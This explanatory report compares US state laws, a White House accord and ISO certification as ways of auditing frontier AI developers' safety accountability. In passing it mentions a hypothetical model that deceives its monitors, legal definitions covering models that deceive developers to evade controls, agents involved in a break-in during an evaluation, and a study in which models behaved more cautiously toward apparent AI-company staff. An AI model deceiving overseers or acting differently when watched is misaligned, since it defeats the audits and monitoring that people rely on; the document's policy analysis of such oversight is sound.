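An AI company is accountable if someone has to answer for the safety of its systems and faces consequences for failing. Auditors can check much of this more easily than they can rule out a hidden objective, because appointments, reports and penalties leave records. Three American states have passed laws that require such records from frontier developers. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

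### Which parts can an auditor check?

The table divides accountability into six parts. Records can settle most of them as narrow claims, but each leaves a harder question open.

| Part | Useful records | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A named person is responsible | A dated appointment with listed duties | Whether that person could stop a release |
| The company publishes a safety framework | Its website, including past versions | Whether the framework is strict enough |
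| The company reports incidents on time | Internal messages and the report, with times | Whether staff recognised every incident |
| The auditor has no conflict of interest | Contracts, shareholdings and past work | Whether hope of future work affects the verdict |
| Violations lead to penalties | Court records | Whether anyone detected every violation |
| Warnings change decisions | Plans dated before and after each warning | What the company would have done anyway |

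Warnings are the hardest to assess. Suppose employees raise 40 safety concerns in a year and the company changes its plans after 12 of them. It may have intended to make some of those changes anyway, and it may have been right to reject many of the other 28 concerns. An auditor could look closely at rejected warnings that later proved correct, such as the emails about weak security that OpenAI's executives received before the July break-in, but this works only in hindsight.

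California and Illinois require large developers to let employees who work on critical risks report dangers anonymously, send them monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with directors every quarter. An auditor can then establish who knew about a danger and when. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

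### Three state laws

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

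New York and Illinois copied most of California's requirements. The wording on frameworks differs slightly between California and New York, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York wording should give an auditor more to check.

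California, New York and Illinois all considered requiring outside audits, but only Illinois kept the requirement, in SB 315. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that early Californian proposals included outside audits, but SB 53 does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, which required an annual audit. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, dropped that requirement.

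| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | September 2026 |
| Published safety documents | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A roadmap for safety controls |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None among its four commitments |
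| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | Yes, with no completion date |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

To check whether a report was on time, an auditor has to know when the reporting period began. Suppose an engineer writes at 3 p.m. on Monday that a model has deceived its monitors in a dangerous way. A committee confirms at 10 a.m. on Thursday that this is a critical incident, and the company reports it at noon on Friday. That is 26 hours after the committee's decision but 93 hours after the engineer's message. Illinois counts from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the report probably missed the state's 72-hour deadline by 21 hours. New York's law lists both starting points, joined by "or", so the company could argue that it met the deadline. In California, the company would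 still have had over a week to report.

It can be harder to decide whether an event counts as a critical incident. Most of the definitions require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the July break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. One definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A company could therefore conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

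The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, so an absence of fines may mean that companies complied or that the attorney general did not sue.

### The accord's deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it may lead to federal legislation.

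The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

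Anyone with access to the contracts and minutes could confirm these steps. But as Stan points out, the promise sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise without completing an audit in 2027. Illinois law is only a little stricter. It requires developers to retain an auditor every year and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, but sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it.

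The order of the deadlines is also awkward because companies may hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. An auditor hired that early may be tempted to help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work.

### What would the auditor audit against?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties under the law, which include following its own framework. The developer therefore writes many of the rules the auditor judges it by.

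A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one framework promises to withhold any model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous virology tasks, and another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models that raise concern. If a developer releases a model that completes 23% of the tasks, an auditor can show that it broke the first promise but would struggle to show that it broke the second. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new state office can make detailed rules, which could reduce this problem in New York.

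Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have standards for gathering evidence, and separate accounting rules for what a company's accounts must contain. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the accounting rules. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that there is also no standard for what makes an AI audit rigorous.

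### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. These are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work, including those for assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and correcting problems.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue these certificates. ISO (2025) explains that it adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. It also sets competence criteria for the auditors, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) connects with how new this market is. Together, the standards create a chain of checks:

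1. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.
2. The certification body checks that the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001.
3. The company checks its own models.

None of these steps requires an outsider to test a model. Suppose a company's policy requires a jailbreak test before each release and a senior manager's signed decision on the result. An auditor samples three releases and finds a test report and a signed decision for each. The company has followed its policy, even if one report shows that 30% of the attacks succeeded and the manager approved the release anyway.

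The certificate is still useful evidence that the company has a working procedure and people responsible for it. It does not show that a model is safe, or that the company's limit for acceptable risk is sensible. Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year, and a frontier developer may release several models between audits.

Some newer schemes include tests. One combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with a certificate called AIUC-1 that involves testing AI agents every quarter.

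### Who chooses, pays and accredits?

| | Chooses and pays the auditor | Rules on independence | Accredits the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest in each other, and no payment that depends on the result | Nobody |
| White House accord | The developer | Not defined | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company seeking it | Impartiality rules for certification bodies | An accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation |

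The Illinois rules became stricter as the bill went through the legislature. In May, the Republican leader in the state senate said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then required auditors to show that they are competent and have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, though they do not need a licence. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to list the team, its methods and any conflicts of interest.

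A developer cannot pay more for a favourable report, but it can still hire a different firm the next year if it dislikes the first one's findings. The state could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering the law among large developers, so it could collect the auditors' fees in the same way.

The accord has fewer protections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes it but objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She warns about firms that audit controls they helped design, and about reports too narrow to cover major risks. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent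 review of the auditors' work.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and the disclosures she proposes would be cheap. Accreditation is a weaker remedy for frontier models, because the existing scheme under ISO/IEC 42006 tests whether auditors can assess a management system, not whether they can find a dangerous capability.

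Auditors' independence also depends on what they can access. Illinois auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents, though the company can make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. The law does not mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Redactions limit what others learn from the report, and the copy the developer sends to state officials is also redacted.

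Auditors who work inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, can talk to the people they need. But Chiodo warns that they may make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Models may also behave differently with these auditors. Krywko reports an experiment by the nonprofit Transluce in which models gave more cautious answers to users they identified as employees of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor with a staff account should repeat important tests from an ordinary customer's account.

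### Who could write the missing criteria?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) examines accountability under California's SB 53. Under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, then verifies what they claim. Singer and colleagues say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. They also say the level of detail in companies' frameworks is an early choice that will shape the law's effects for years.

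More detail would make the frameworks easier to audit, but SB 53 would still lack an outside check. Independent experts are also hard to find. Since working on the report, for example, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

The companies may write common criteria themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, first proposed the body, which would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, examines them and fines those that break the rules.

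Such a body could bring together scarce experts and apply the same tests to every company, which would make results comparable. Its members would also have an interest in tests they could all pass. FINRA has power over brokers because the law requires most of them to belong to it and a federal agency supervises it. If the new body lacked similar legal backing, an AI company could leave it after failing a test.

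### Voluntary or mandatory audits?

Supporters of voluntary audits can cite the lack of agreed methods. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. Singer and colleagues, who favour state oversight, also warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. Voluntary arrangements can start sooner and change more easily. The accord's companies must hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois gave developers almost 18 months. METR's access at Anthropic also exceeds what the Illinois law guarantees.

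A company can withdraw from a voluntary audit when the findings become damaging, and the companies with the most to hide may never agree to one. A legal duty covers every developer above its threshold and can require them to publish unfavourable findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing cannot change companies' behaviour by itself. She also wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix the problems found.

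The lack of methods is a good reason not to let a release depend on one auditor's overall opinion that a model is safe, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest of the audit voluntary. An auditor can already check when a company reported an incident, whether it followed a numerical limit in its framework, and who paid for an evaluation. A law can require those checks now and require auditors to state which criteria they used for everything else.

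Illinois law comes close to this, but it lacks a duty to fix problems, which Bogen recommends. Auditors must explain any material failures to comply and may recommend improvements, which the developer can decline. The attorney general can still seek a penalty if the developer broke its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would go further by requiring frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports were at least equivalent. The accord has no such incident reporting rules, so the companies that signed it will still need to meet the Illinois requirements in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers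 run a trial audit before then. The auditors hired under the accord could carry it out.
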